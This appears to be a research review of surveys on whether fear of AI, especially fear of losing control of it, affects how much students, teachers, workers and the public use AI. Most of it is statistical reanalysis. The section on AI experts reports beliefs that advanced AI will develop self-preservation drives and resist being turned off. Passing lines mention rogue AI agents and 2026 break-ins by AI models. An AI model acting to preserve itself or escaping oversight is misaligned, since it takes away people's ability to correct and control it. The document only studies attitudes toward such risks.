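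Wang and Liu's figures suggest that AI anxiety is a weak barrier to adoption, although they call it "a strong and unique barrier to adoption". If a student with average intention to use AI became one standard deviation more anxious, her intention would drop from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The published correlations imply that the model would still explain about 44.7% of the variation in intention without anxiety. Anxiety's effect on reported use through intention is even smaller, at about −0.03 (−0.085 × 0.391).

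The article does not print its four anxiety statements. It describes AI anxiety as including fear of depending too much on AI, doubts about whether its answers are accurate and culturally sensitive, and a sense that it threatens the human side of language learning. It also mentions unease about more autonomous systems, but this unease may not be about AI escaping human control.

Wang and Liu also used software to classify 39,310 online posts and reviews about DeepSeek, of which 11.0% were negative. They treat this as support for their finding on anxiety. But a negative post could just be a complaint about wrong answers, and the posts were written by different people from those who took the survey.

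### Why would habit lower intention?

*A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Diao, Li and Zhou, 2024) found a positive correlation of about 0.3 between habit and intention to use generative AI, based on five studies with 1,844 students. This is strangely low, because people who are in the habit of using a tool normally intend to keep using it.

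Wang and Liu had predicted a negative link, though they call the result counterintuitive. They suggest that early "habits" with AI take conscious effort, or that the score reflects established study routines that AI disrupts. The second explanation is more plausible. Habit also had a correlation of −0.358 with reported use. If the statements were about using DeepSeek, people in the habit of using it would be using it less, which is close to a contradiction. The statements may have measured a habit of studying without AI, or the researchers may have accidentally reversed the scores.

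Reversed habit scores would not change the result for anxiety, because reversing one factor in a regression changes only the sign of that factor's coefficient. But including habit in the regression could hide part of anxiety's effect. If anxious students avoid AI and so never form a habit of using it, comparing students with equal habit scores removes some of the difference that anxiety made. The simple correlation of −0.202 does not have this problem, though it includes the influence of everything else that differs between anxious and calm students.

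### What the meta-analysis leaves out

Diao and colleagues combined 27 studies of college students, published up to May 2024. The studies' samples add up to about 10,600 students. Diao and colleagues' total is 33,833 because they counted many students several times, once for each factor. Attitude had the strongest correlation with intention to use generative AI (0.576), followed by expected performance (0.389).

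They did not calculate an average for anxiety, because they dropped any factor with fewer than three results. Only two of the studies in their table list one:

- Among 190 students in mainland China, the figure for technology anxiety was −0.383.
- Among 226 other students in mainland China, the figure for anxiety about AI ethics was −0.087.

The table mixes correlations with regression coefficients, so these figures may not be comparable. They could also differ because nervousness about technology discourages students more than ethical worry does. One study of each is not enough to tell.

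### What 398 American students were afraid of

Kizorek (2025) surveyed 400 US college students for the doctoral dissertation *Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* and analyzed 398 of the responses. The survey used the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which people's intention to do something depends on their attitude toward it, whether they feel able to do it, and whether others seem to approve of it.

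Students' AI anxiety correlated weakly with their intention to use AI (−0.240) and their reported use (−0.265). Attitude correlated much more strongly with both (0.794 and 0.740). The published correlations imply that, controlling for gender and attitude, anxiety has a coefficient of about −0.08 on intention, almost the same as in Wang and Liu's survey.

The dissertation prints all 21 anxiety statements, which show what the score measured. This table groups them by subject. The averages are on a scale from 1 to 7 and are matched to the statements on the assumption that the numbered results follow the order in the appendix.

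| Subject | Statements | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI | 1 | 5.8 |
| Unreliable information | 1 | 5.6 |
| Cheating, plagiarism and university rules | 3 | 5.1 |
| Privacy | 1 | 5.1 |
| Dependence, laziness or weaker thinking | 5 | 4.6 |
| Jobs | 2 | 4.5 |
| AI's speed, intelligence or growing role in society | 2 | 4.5 |
| Learning about, using or discussing AI | 6 | 3.4 |

Kizorek introduces "AI anxiety" as the fear that AI may spiral out of control and threaten humanity, but none of the study's statements is about AI escaping human control. The closest, about being afraid of how smart and fast new AI products are, averaged only 4.1. *GenAI Use and GenAI-Assisted Learning Procrastination in University Students* similarly defines AI anxiety as fear or agitation about out-of-control AI, but studies anxiety about learning to use AI. Neither study tested whether fear of uncontrollable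 AI keeps students from using it, though a reader who sees only the definitions could conclude that it does.

University rules could also explain part of the link between anxiety and use. Suppose Ana and Ben are students who find AI equally unthreatening, but Ana's university bans it for coursework and Ben's encourages it. Ana will agree that using ChatGPT might violate university policy, which raises her anxiety score, and she will probably use AI less. The ban caused both the higher score and the lower use, so reassuring Ana about AI would not make her use it more.

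The measure of use partly reflects enthusiasm, because it includes statements about loving to read AI news and being "obsessed" with using AI. A student who dislikes AI but uses it for every assignment would get a score that understates her use.

### Using AI, but carefully or secretly

Fear of getting into trouble may change how students use AI more than whether they use it. In 2025, 42 master's students of English at an Algerian university, all of whom had used AI for their studies, rated statements about it from 1 to 5. They reported less guilt (3.05) than worry that teachers would see them as lazy or dishonest (3.62). They tended to agree that they avoided AI when it might cause academic problems (4.07) and heavily edited its text to avoid detection (3.98).

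These averages come from a very small group and do not show whether the more anxious students were more likely to avoid AI. A student who rewrites a chatbot's essay so that nobody notices is still using AI. If such students are reluctant to admit this in a survey, fear of punishment will appear to lower use more than it does.

High school students show another gap between plans and behavior. *Predictors of High School Students’ Intentions and Behaviors* reports no significant link between AI anxiety and intention to use AI learning tools (0.056, p = 0.123). But more anxious students were less likely to:

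- seek help from AI (−0.112)
- evaluate its answers (−0.131)
- apply its output (−0.247)

A study that measured only intention would have missed these links. The links do not suggest that anxiety made students more careful, since careful students should evaluate AI's answers more. However, students who rarely ask AI for help have fewer answers to evaluate.

### Trainee teachers in Northern Cyprus

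Cantaş, Celep and Batur (2026), in *The predictive effects of AI anxiety on 21st-century skills*, kept the four subscales of the AI Anxiety Scale separate. In spring 2024, they gave a 16-statement version to 396 trainee teachers at four universities. The outcomes were self-rated skills, such as critical thinking and leadership, and interest in lifelong learning. The researchers did not ask about willingness to use AI or actual use, so the results are only indirect evidence about use.

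Total AI anxiety was unrelated to overall skills (0.016, p = 0.744). The subscales gave a different picture for three of the five kinds of skill. Trainees with more learning anxiety rated their career awareness lower, and the table shows the results for the other two:

| Subscale | Critical thinking and problem-solving | Social responsibility and leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | −0.269 (significant) | 0.087 |
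| Job replacement | 0.178 | −0.361 (significant) |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 0.158 | 0.220 (significant) |
| AI configuration | −0.058 | 0.001 |

Trainees who were more afraid of job replacement rated their social responsibility and leadership lower, while those who were more afraid of misuse and lost control rated them higher. This may be because people with a strong sense of social responsibility worry more about misuse of AI, which is the subject of the example statement for sociotechnical blindness.

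But chance alone could easily have produced the positive result, which has a p-value of 0.030 and is one of 20 coefficients across five kinds of skill. The two fears also overlap heavily, as they did among Weber and colleagues' medical workers. The published standard errors imply that the other subscales account for roughly three-quarters of the variation in each fear. This overlap may explain the opposite signs, as it may have in that survey. For trainees who are one standard deviation higher on both fears, the model predicts a leadership score only 0.14 standard deviations lower.

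The result for learning anxiety is more convincing because its p-value is below 0.001 and this subscale overlaps much less with the others. Even so, some trainees may be anxious about learning AI because they doubt their ability to solve problems.

### Serving teachers

Employed teachers are a better group for testing whether fear of being replaced discourages AI use. Verano‑Tacoronte, Bolívar‑Cruz and Sosa‑Cabrera (2025), in *Are university teachers ready for generative artificial intelligence?*, asked 249 teachers at Spanish public universities about three fears and their intention to use ChatGPT.

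| Fear | Link with intention to use ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT will change or devalue the academic profession | Not significant |
| The teacher will misuse ChatGPT in their own work | Negative, partly because ChatGPT seems harder to use and less useful |
| ChatGPT will harm students' learning | Negative, partly because ChatGPT seems less useful |

This pattern fits the earlier argument that a fear lowers use mainly when avoiding AI would help. A lecturer who worries about using ChatGPT improperly can remove the risk by not using it, and one who worries about students' learning can keep it out of her seminars. Neither choice would do much to protect the profession. But the survey did not measure fear of losing control of AI, and fear for the profession could still raise use among some teachers and lower it among others, with the two effects cancelling out.

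Studies of teachers do discuss control, but usually control over teaching. *Development and validation of a scale on the difficulties of AI technology* lists "loss of instructional control" among schoolteachers' difficulties. The term refers to the fear that relying on AI will erode teachers' professional autonomy, not the fear that AI will escape human control.

Dai, Ni and colleagues (2026) come somewhat closer in *GenAI as a frenemy in teaching*. They asked 287 teachers in 27 countries and regions how autonomous they considered generative AI in education, with six options ranging from the teacher doing everything to AI running the teaching by itself. About half chose one of the two lowest levels, and only 11 chose one of the two highest.

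Most of the teachers wanted to keep full control of their teaching, and aversion to risk was a significant factor in whether they intended to use AI. They also worried more about students using it than about using it themselves. A teacher could hold these views about AI's role in the classroom without fearing for humanity.

The study cannot show how common AI use is among teachers, because it accepted only people who had already used generative AI. Of these, 78% had used it for teaching. The researchers collected their data between September 2023 and May 2024, so the figure is old. There is especially little evidence about schoolteachers. *AI anxiety and teacher innovative intentions* notes that most research on AI anxiety has sampled university students or office workers.

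### When others expect people to use AI

Students and teachers cannot always choose whether to use AI. A professor may assign it, or a university may build it into the software that everyone uses. In principle, this should weaken any link between fear and use, because people who fear AI would have to use it too.

Kizorek's survey allows a rough test of whether social approval changes the link between anxiety and AI use. Kizorek tested whether anxiety changes the link between social approval and use, which is mathematically the same. The dissertation's tables label the outcome as intention, but the coefficients match its published correlations for reported use.

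At an average level of approval, the coefficient for anxiety was −0.220. The interaction was −0.021 (p = 0.608), which implies these values:

| Social approval of AI use | Coefficient for anxiety |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.20 |
| Average | −0.22 |
| One standard deviation above average | −0.24 |

The coefficient moves slightly away from zero as approval rises, whereas it would move toward zero if approval weakened the link. Given the margin of error, strong approval could shrink the coefficient to about −0.16 at most. So there is no sign that approval makes anxiety matter much less among these students.

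Encouragement is weaker than a requirement, though, and the approval score measures both poorly because it includes statements about classmates breaking the rules on AI and handing in plagiarized work. A better test would compare students who agreed and disagreed with one of its other statements, that a professor has assigned AI in class. The result would still be hard to interpret, because an assignment to use AI also removes the fear of being accused of cheating. Requiring AI could therefore lower students' anxiety scores without changing their other fears.

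Fear may matter more for optional activities than for compulsory ones. *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* cites survey data in which trainee teachers who found AI platforms complex were more anxious about learning AI, and this anxiety could halve their chance of enrolling in optional workshops.

Some evidence suggests that people can become more accepting of AI without becoming less afraid of it. *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course* describes a course in which trainee teachers worked with AI. Their acceptance of AI rose, including how useful and easy they expected it to be, but none of the four kinds of AI anxiety changed significantly. Fear of misuse and lost control had apparently not been holding back their acceptance.

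Requirements to use AI can also create fears. *From technology anxiety to technology symbiosis*, a study of mid-career foreign language teachers in China, links their anxiety about professional autonomy to mandates that institutions often impose through teaching platforms and staff evaluations. Such a teacher would appear in usage logs as an AI user, even if she uses it only because her employer requires it.

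## Consultants, scientists and AI experts: what those who hold back say

Most of the surveys above asked people to rate fears that researchers had chosen. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) instead asked scientists who write code for their research but avoid AI to give their reasons in their own words.

### Why some scientists don't program with AI

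The survey ran in July and August 2025 and covered 868 scientists, nearly all at US universities. Among the 760 who said how often they program with generative AI, the most common answer was "sometimes". About a quarter had either never tried it or tried it and given up.

The researchers asked these people why, and 210 wrote an answer. Many gave more than one reason:

| Reason for not using AI | Answers |
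|---|---|
| Wanting to develop their own skills | 45 |
| Ethics | 45 |
| No need for it | 42 |
| It saves no time | 41 |
| Its code or information is unreliable | 40 |
| Existing tools are good enough | 21 |
| Unfamiliar with the tools | 19 |
| Privacy | 10 |
| Enjoying programming | 9 |
| No time to learn a new tool | 9 |
| No interest | 7 |
| Using it only in narrow cases | 7 |
| Work too specialized for AI | 4 |
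| Trouble fitting it into existing software | 2 |
| Cost or access | 1 |

Neither fear of AI escaping human control nor fear of losing a job to AI is on the list. If either came up, it was probably counted under ethics, which the researchers defined to include "broader societal risks". In that category, environmental harm came up 25 times, the practices of AI companies 24 times and general mistrust of AI 13 times. AI making code worse everywhere and professional ethics came up five times each, and scientists in general losing the ability to program came up twice.

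The sample answer for mistrust, that AI has "serious limitations", is a complaint about quality, although mistrust sounds closest to fear of losing control. Another scientist accused AI companies of "highly immoral practices despite recognizing the negative impacts of their work". They may have meant that companies warn about uncontrollable AI while building it, or they may have meant copyright and electricity use. A few answers could therefore include the fear. But the researchers created a separate theme for only two mentions of lost programming skills, so they would probably have done the same if several people had clearly written about losing control of AI.

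If none of the 210 answers named the fear, a standard rule of thumb (3 divided by 210) suggests that at most about 1.4% of similar non-users would name it. The share who have the fear could be higher. For example, a biologist may worry that AI will escape human control but avoid it for programming only because its code is full of bugs. She would write about the bugs, and her fear's absence from the survey results would be correct, because it isn't her reason for avoiding AI.

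Another biologist may feel so uneasy about AI that he gives up at the first bug, then honestly blames the bug, and the survey would miss the influence of his fear. People tend to write down whatever comes to mind first, and the average answer contained only 1.4 reasons. The answers are therefore good evidence that these scientists rarely think of lost control as their reason for avoiding AI, but weaker evidence that fear of it doesn't influence them.

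The researchers also asked only non-users, so they could not check whether users had the same worries. A better survey would start with the open question and then ask users and non-users to rate the same list of fears.

Fear of losing control should also make people warier of agents than of chatbots. Of the 609 users who named their main tool, 64% chose ChatGPT and only 17 chose Claude Code or Cursor, which can carry out programming tasks with less supervision. The scientists answered a year before the break-ins of 2026, which might have made the fear come to mind more easily.

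### Anxiety among consultants who already use AI

Wolfe and colleagues tested their extended version of UTAUT at a multinational consulting firm. Of the 2,257 employees who took part, 1,256 (56%) used AI tools in their regular work. Use differed significantly by rank:

| Rank | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Analysts | 57% |
| Consultants | 50% |
| Managers | 58% |
| Directors | 70% |

Region made almost no difference, with between 55% and 58% using AI in each. Differences by years of experience were not statistically significant.

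The researchers measured anxiety with the 2003 UTAUT statements adapted to AI, none of which concerns AI acting on its own. Anxiety differed by rank, region and experience, but rank and experience each explained only about 3% of the variation, and region about 1%.

The tests show that the groups differed but not which ones were more anxious, and the paper does not give the groups' average scores. Wolfe and colleagues suggest ways to reduce anxiety among less senior employees, but they do not show that these employees were more anxious.

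They also did not report whether more anxious users used AI less often. Anxiety differed between ranks while frequency of use did not, but the differences in anxiety were too small to show that anxiety has no effect on use. Even if anxiety and frequency of use had a correlation of −0.3, the differences in anxiety between ranks would explain only about 0.3% of the variation in frequency (0.033 × 0.3²), which a survey of this size would probably miss.

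Most users also scored near the top of the frequency scale. They averaged about 4.3, where 5 meant using AI several times a day, so there was little variation for anxiety to explain.

The largest gap is that the 1,001 non-users did not answer the anxiety questions. Wolfe and colleagues reasoned that people need experience with AI to judge it. That makes sense for questions about ease of use, but anxiety may be why some people have no experience, and the analysis would miss them.

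For *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) asked 296 Polish students about both their fear of AI and how often they used it. Students who were more uncomfortable interacting with AI had a worse attitude toward it as a coworker (r = −0.562), and students with a better attitude used it more often (r = 0.568, although one table prints this with a minus sign).

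The paper does not report the correlation between discomfort and use. The two published figures are compatible with any value from −1 to about 0.36, so uncomfortable students may have used AI less than others or slightly more.

### Three months of surveys in Guangdong

In *Does AI-Driven Technostress Promote or Hinder Employees’ Artificial Intelligence Adoption Intention?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied where anxiety comes from and what it leads to. They surveyed employees of 11 companies in Guangdong, China, three times between January and April 2023, and 301 of the original 400 completed all three surveys.

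1. In the first survey, employees reported how often they faced obstructive demands, such as crashes and malfunctions in AI tools.
2. A month later, they completed the AI Anxiety Scale.
3. After another month, they rated their intention to adopt AI at work.

Employees who reported more obstructive demands were more anxious a month later (r = 0.55), and more anxious employees had less intention to adopt AI a month after that (r = −0.53). Chang and colleagues estimated that obstructive demands affected intention partly through anxiety. The confidence interval for this indirect effect ran from −0.29 to −0.08, and the remaining direct effect was −0.34. If the true indirect effect is near the middle of its interval, about −0.18, it accounts for roughly a third of the total effect. The link between obstructive demands and anxiety was weaker among employees who were confident in their ability to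 use AI.

The link between anxiety and intention is stronger than most of those above and runs in the opposite direction from the one in Weber and colleagues' survey of medical workers. Agreement bias would produce a positive link, so it cannot explain this negative one. Because the questions were spread over three months, someone's mood on one day is also less likely to have affected all their answers.

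However, the researchers measured each factor only once. An employee who already disliked AI in January might complain more about crashes in the first survey, report more anxiety in the second and express less intention to use AI in the third, even if none of these caused the next. To rule this out, the researchers would also need to measure intention at the start and check whether anxiety predicted a change in it.

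The study also cannot show which fear mattered, because it combined all 21 statements into one score. Cronbach's alpha was 0.98, which implies an average correlation of about 0.70 between statements. Employees who worried about taking an AI class therefore usually worried about uncontrollable AI too, so separate subscale scores might not have helped much. Crashes could even have raised scores on the statement that AI may get out of control and malfunction.

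Chang and colleagues did not measure AI use. They chose companies that relied heavily on AI, so some employees may have had to use it whether or not they intended to. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Based Precision Mental Health Technologies Among Psychology Trainees* reports a similar indirect link (−0.20) between anxiety and intention, through perceived risk and attitudes. It too concerns AI anxiety in general.

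### Fear of missing out on AI

Some worries about AI may make people use it more. People with a fear of missing out worry that others are gaining an advantage from AI while they fall behind. Like fear of losing a job, this gives people a personal reason to learn the tools.

Petrova (2026), in *Fear of missing out on AI is linked to anxiety and depression*, describes a survey of 557 US adults by the psychologist Chi-Lin Yu. More than one in nine scored high on fear of missing out on AI, which was more common among women and younger adults. People who did better on a 20-question test about AI had less of this fear, but general attitudes toward AI, including concern about issues such as loss of control, did not predict it. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may therefore be as likely as anyone else to worry about being left behind.

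Nearly 40% of Yu's participants agreed that they were concerned about AI developing faster than they had expected. In this questionnaire, that answer counts toward fear of missing out, and some people who gave it may just want to catch up. In an opinion poll, the same answer might look like support for slowing AI down.

Petrova mentions no measure of AI use, but Dolan's *NoAIphobia* (2026) describes a survey of 393 US students that provides some evidence about it. Fear of falling behind classmates was the strongest predictor of dependence on AI, ahead of expecting AI to save time or improve the quality of one's work.

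*Dataset for AI dependence model* (Lee and Kim, 2025) reports that students who were more dependent on AI felt more anxious about losing access to it, which was associated with a stronger intention to keep using it. But they also worried more that others would judge them for using AI, which was associated with a weaker intention to continue.

All 393 students already used AI for schoolwork, so the survey cannot show that fear of missing out makes people start using it. The students also answered all the questions at the same time, and those who depend on AI might justify it by saying that their classmates use it too. A stronger test would measure the fear among non-users and record, a few months later, who had started using AI.

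The learning subscale of the AI Anxiety Scale includes worry about failing to keep up, so fear of missing out could also offset the effects of other fears in the total score.

### What AI experts believe about control

Few people in these surveys are likely to know much about the technical arguments for fearing uncontrollable AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, who had worked in machine learning or studied it at graduate level. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements, shown below, formed two sets of related beliefs. The first three describe AI as a controllable tool, and the last two describe it as an uncontrollable agent.

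| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, academics | Average, safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
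| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |

These beliefs correlate, but the evidence doesn't show that experts split into two groups with the distinct worldviews Field describes. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Experts who knew more about AI safety were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. The survey asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals may all seek things like self-preservation. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of the term. Experts who were more familiar with it were somewhat less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

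The gap was larger for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with the concept, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 people were familiar with it, so the 15% is about four people.

Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with safety research, which is nearly the reverse of Johnson and Verdicchio's argument that fear of uncontrollable AI comes from misunderstanding. However, a few safety researchers could account for much of the correlation of −0.23. Their published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only about seven of them. If they scored two standard deviations higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, the gap in beliefs between the two groups would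 produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference within either group.

It is also unclear whether learning about AI safety makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to read about it. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, three of which warned about the dangers of technology. Their views changed little, but a single passage provides much less than a working knowledge of AI safety. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

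Field does not report how much these experts use AI tools, so the survey provides no evidence on whether those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent use it less.

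## The American public and other countries in 2026

Most of the studies above cover particular groups, such as nurses, students and consultants. National polls cover whole populations, but hardly any report whether people who fear losing control of AI also use it.

### How many Americans fear losing control of AI

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of the two threats the poll asked them to compare, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents.

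The 33% comes closer than the 73% to measuring fear of uncontrollable AI, but it only ranks two worries and doesn't show how strong either one is.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI is developing too fast and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People can want this safeguard without expecting a disaster, just as most airline passengers want the government to inspect planes but still board calmly. About as many respondents wanted the government to protect workers, so control did not stand out from other priorities.

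Polls that let people name or compare several worries about AI suggest that loss of control is not the main one. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) found that in May 2026 fewer people were concerned about existential risk than about misinformation, jobs or privacy. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Americans who called AI unsafe mainly cited, in their own words, inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. "Control" here may refer more to rules for AI companies than to the ability to stop an AI system.

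Quinnipiac interviewed people after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents and after the break-ins of 2026 had become public. Yet the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives had changed little since March, at 53%. People may judge the danger to humanity separately from the tools they use themselves.

### Fear for jobs, and use at work

Americans are much more worried about other people's jobs than about their own. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. But Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. YouGov found a similar contrast across several Western countries, where 16% to 27% of workers were worried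 about AI's effect on their current job.

Two men interviewed about these polls illustrate why fear of losing a job and fear of uncontrollable AI could affect use differently. Scott Segal, a social worker quoted by Daily Sabah, regularly uses AI to find health care resources for patients. He thinks it could soon replace him and says he is planning ahead. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted by Fortune, worries most about losing his job, but he also brought up the film *Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI goes.

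Meanwhile, AI use at work has grown. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of people using AI daily at work rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% in November, and the share never using it at work fell from 58% to 45%. Nearly all the rise in daily use came before August.

### How many Americans use AI

In February 2026, 49% of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) said they use AI chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024. In 2024, however, Pew asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and only asked those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have counted as a user under the old question but probably not under the new one. The change in the question therefore probably makes the growth look smaller than it was.

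Other polls give different totals. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended the day before Pew's began, 63% of Americans had used AI, but only 23% used it regularly. A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found even more users, as did a December 2025 survey reported in *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group.

| Source | Date of survey | What counts as use | Share of adults |
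|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Using AI chatbots | 49% |
| YouGov | February 2026 | Having used AI | 63% |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | Using a language model in the past week | 65% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026 | Naming at least one use of AI | About 69% |
| Navigator Research | December 2025 | Using AI | 77% |

More people told Rainie and Anderson that they had used a language model in the past week than told Pew that they use chatbots at all. Three months of growth could not explain a gap that large, so much of it must come from differences in the surveys' questions and samples.

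Some people also use AI without thinking of themselves as users. In Pew's survey, 60% said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure. At least 11% of adults must read these summaries without using chatbots. A person who avoids chatbots out of fear may still get answers from AI every day.

### How many people must be both concerned and users

It is tempting to combine the 73% who are concerned with the 49% who use chatbots and conclude that frightened people use AI anyway. The totals show only that some do. Out of every 100 Americans, the number who are both concerned and users has these limits:

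smallest overlap = 73 + 49 − 100 = 22

largest overlap = the smaller of the two groups = 49

Between 22 and 49 of the 73 concerned people (30% to 67%) would then use chatbots. The table shows the results at each limit and in a case where concern and use are unrelated.

| | Concerned people who use chatbots | Everyone else who uses chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap | 22 of 73 (30%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
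| No link | 36 of 73 (49%) | 13 of 27 (49%) |
| Largest overlap | 49 of 73 (67%) | 0 of 27 (0%) |

All three rows produce the same national totals, so the totals are consistent with concerned people using chatbots much less than others, equally often, or much more. The growth since 2024 does not show which is true either, because all 16 points of it could have come from the 27% who are not concerned.

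The two figures also come from polls taken seven months apart. If chatbot use kept growing between February and September, the smallest possible overlap in September was larger than 22.

A broader definition of AI narrows the range. In Quinnipiac's March poll, about 69% named at least one use of AI. Combined with the 73% who were concerned in September, that implies that between 42% and 69% of Americans are both concerned and users, or 58% to 95% of the concerned. Navigator Research found in a single survey that 70% were concerned about the increased use of AI and 77% used it, so at least 47% were both concerned and users, or at least 67% of the concerned.

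So most Americans who are concerned about AI use it in some form. Concern could still reduce use, because the same figures are consistent with every unconcerned American using AI.

The totals give almost no information about whether people who fear losing control of AI use it. If 33% of Americans worry more about autonomous agents than about human misuse and 69% use AI, between 2% and 33% of Americans are in both groups, so between 6% and 100% of those who worry more about agents use AI. Quinnipiac could measure the overlap by asking both questions in one poll and publishing the answers to one broken down by the other.

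### Polls that compare worry among users and non-users

A few polls break down worry about AI by how often people use it, but none measures fear of losing control of AI separately. In November 2025, NORC asked 1,090 adults how often they used AI in their personal lives and whether it would make US society better or worse over the next 20 years. Among daily users, 31% expected it to make society worse, compared with 47% of weekly users, 63% of occasional users and 65% of people who never used it.

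Combining these figures with the size of each group shows how use differs between pessimists and everyone else:

| Personal use of AI | People who expect AI to make society worse | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| At all | 55% | 71% |
| At least weekly | 25% | 50% |
| Daily | 12% | 32% |

More than half of the pessimists use AI, but they use it less often than other people. The gap in whether people use AI at all corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.16. The relative gap in daily use is much larger, with other people almost three times as likely as pessimists to use AI every day. Asking only whether people had ever used AI would miss most of this difference.

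The question about society covers jobs, misinformation and everything else people expect from AI, so these gaps cannot be attributed to fear of losing control of it.

A survey for Google found a much larger difference. Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in September and October 2025. Among heavy users of AI, 14% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 31% of users and 71% of non-users.

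Part of this gap comes from making people choose between concern and excitement. Suppose Priya writes software with AI every day and finds it both thrilling and alarming, while Carl has never tried it, feels no excitement and is slightly uneasy. Priya may say she is more excited and Carl that he is more concerned, even though Priya is more worried than Carl. The question measures excitement as much as worry, and heavy users are likely to be more excited.

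Gallup ran into the same problem when it tested questions for a worldwide survey. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes 48 interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Many participants resisted choosing between hope and worry. One South African proudly called ChatGPT his company's 15th employee but also said "This thing is gonna kill us", on the grounds that it knows people's weaknesses. Gallup decided to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion.

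Pew instead asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't. According to Gizmodo (2026), 83% said they weren't interested, 79% were concerned about how their personal information would be used, 76% didn't trust the answers to be accurate and 55% didn't know how to use chatbots. Loss of control is not among the reasons reported. Pew's respondents may never have had the option to give that reason, so its absence is weaker evidence here than in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, where scientists could have written it in and apparently didn't.

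### Worried people and worried countries

Gallup's worldwide survey, run with Microsoft, has so far covered 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents the first results. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). That period was mostly before Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins.

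Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Worry was highest in the United States, where 74% of adults who had heard of AI said it worried them.

Antipov (2026), in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*, gives the share of people who were worried in each group of users:

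| Country | Daily users | Less frequent users | People who have never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

In both countries, daily users were the least worried and less frequent users were the most worried, more so than people who had never used AI. In the United States, 74% of never-users were worried, the same share as in the whole group, so about 74% of users must have been worried too. By this measure, worried and unworried Americans were about equally likely to have used AI and differed only in how often they used it.

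The American figures come from a fairly small sample. If each of the three groups had about 300 people, the margin of error for the difference between two of them would be about ±7 points. The 12-point gap between daily and less frequent users is probably real, but the 6-point gap between daily users and never-users could be due to chance.

The pattern is different across countries. The United States, the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta are among the most worried countries in the survey. On average, 29% of people in these seven countries use AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

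It isn't a contradiction, because daily users can be calmer than their neighbors in every country even if countries with more daily users are more worried. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each country:

| | Daily users who are worried | Other people who are worried | Everyone who is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 36 of 60 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |
| Country B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
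| Both countries | 38 of 70 (54%) | 68 of 130 (52%) | 106 of 200 (53%) |

In both countries, daily users are 20 points less worried than other people. Country A has six times as many daily users, but its people are much more worried overall because something other than use makes everyone there more anxious, possibly news coverage, a weak job market or distrust of technology companies. An analyst who pooled the two countries would find daily users slightly more worried than everyone else.

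National averages therefore cannot show how fear affects a person's use of AI. For the same reason, Google's combined figures for 21 countries may partly reflect differences between countries. In both India and Mexico, 69% of people were more excited than concerned, compared with 33% in the United States.

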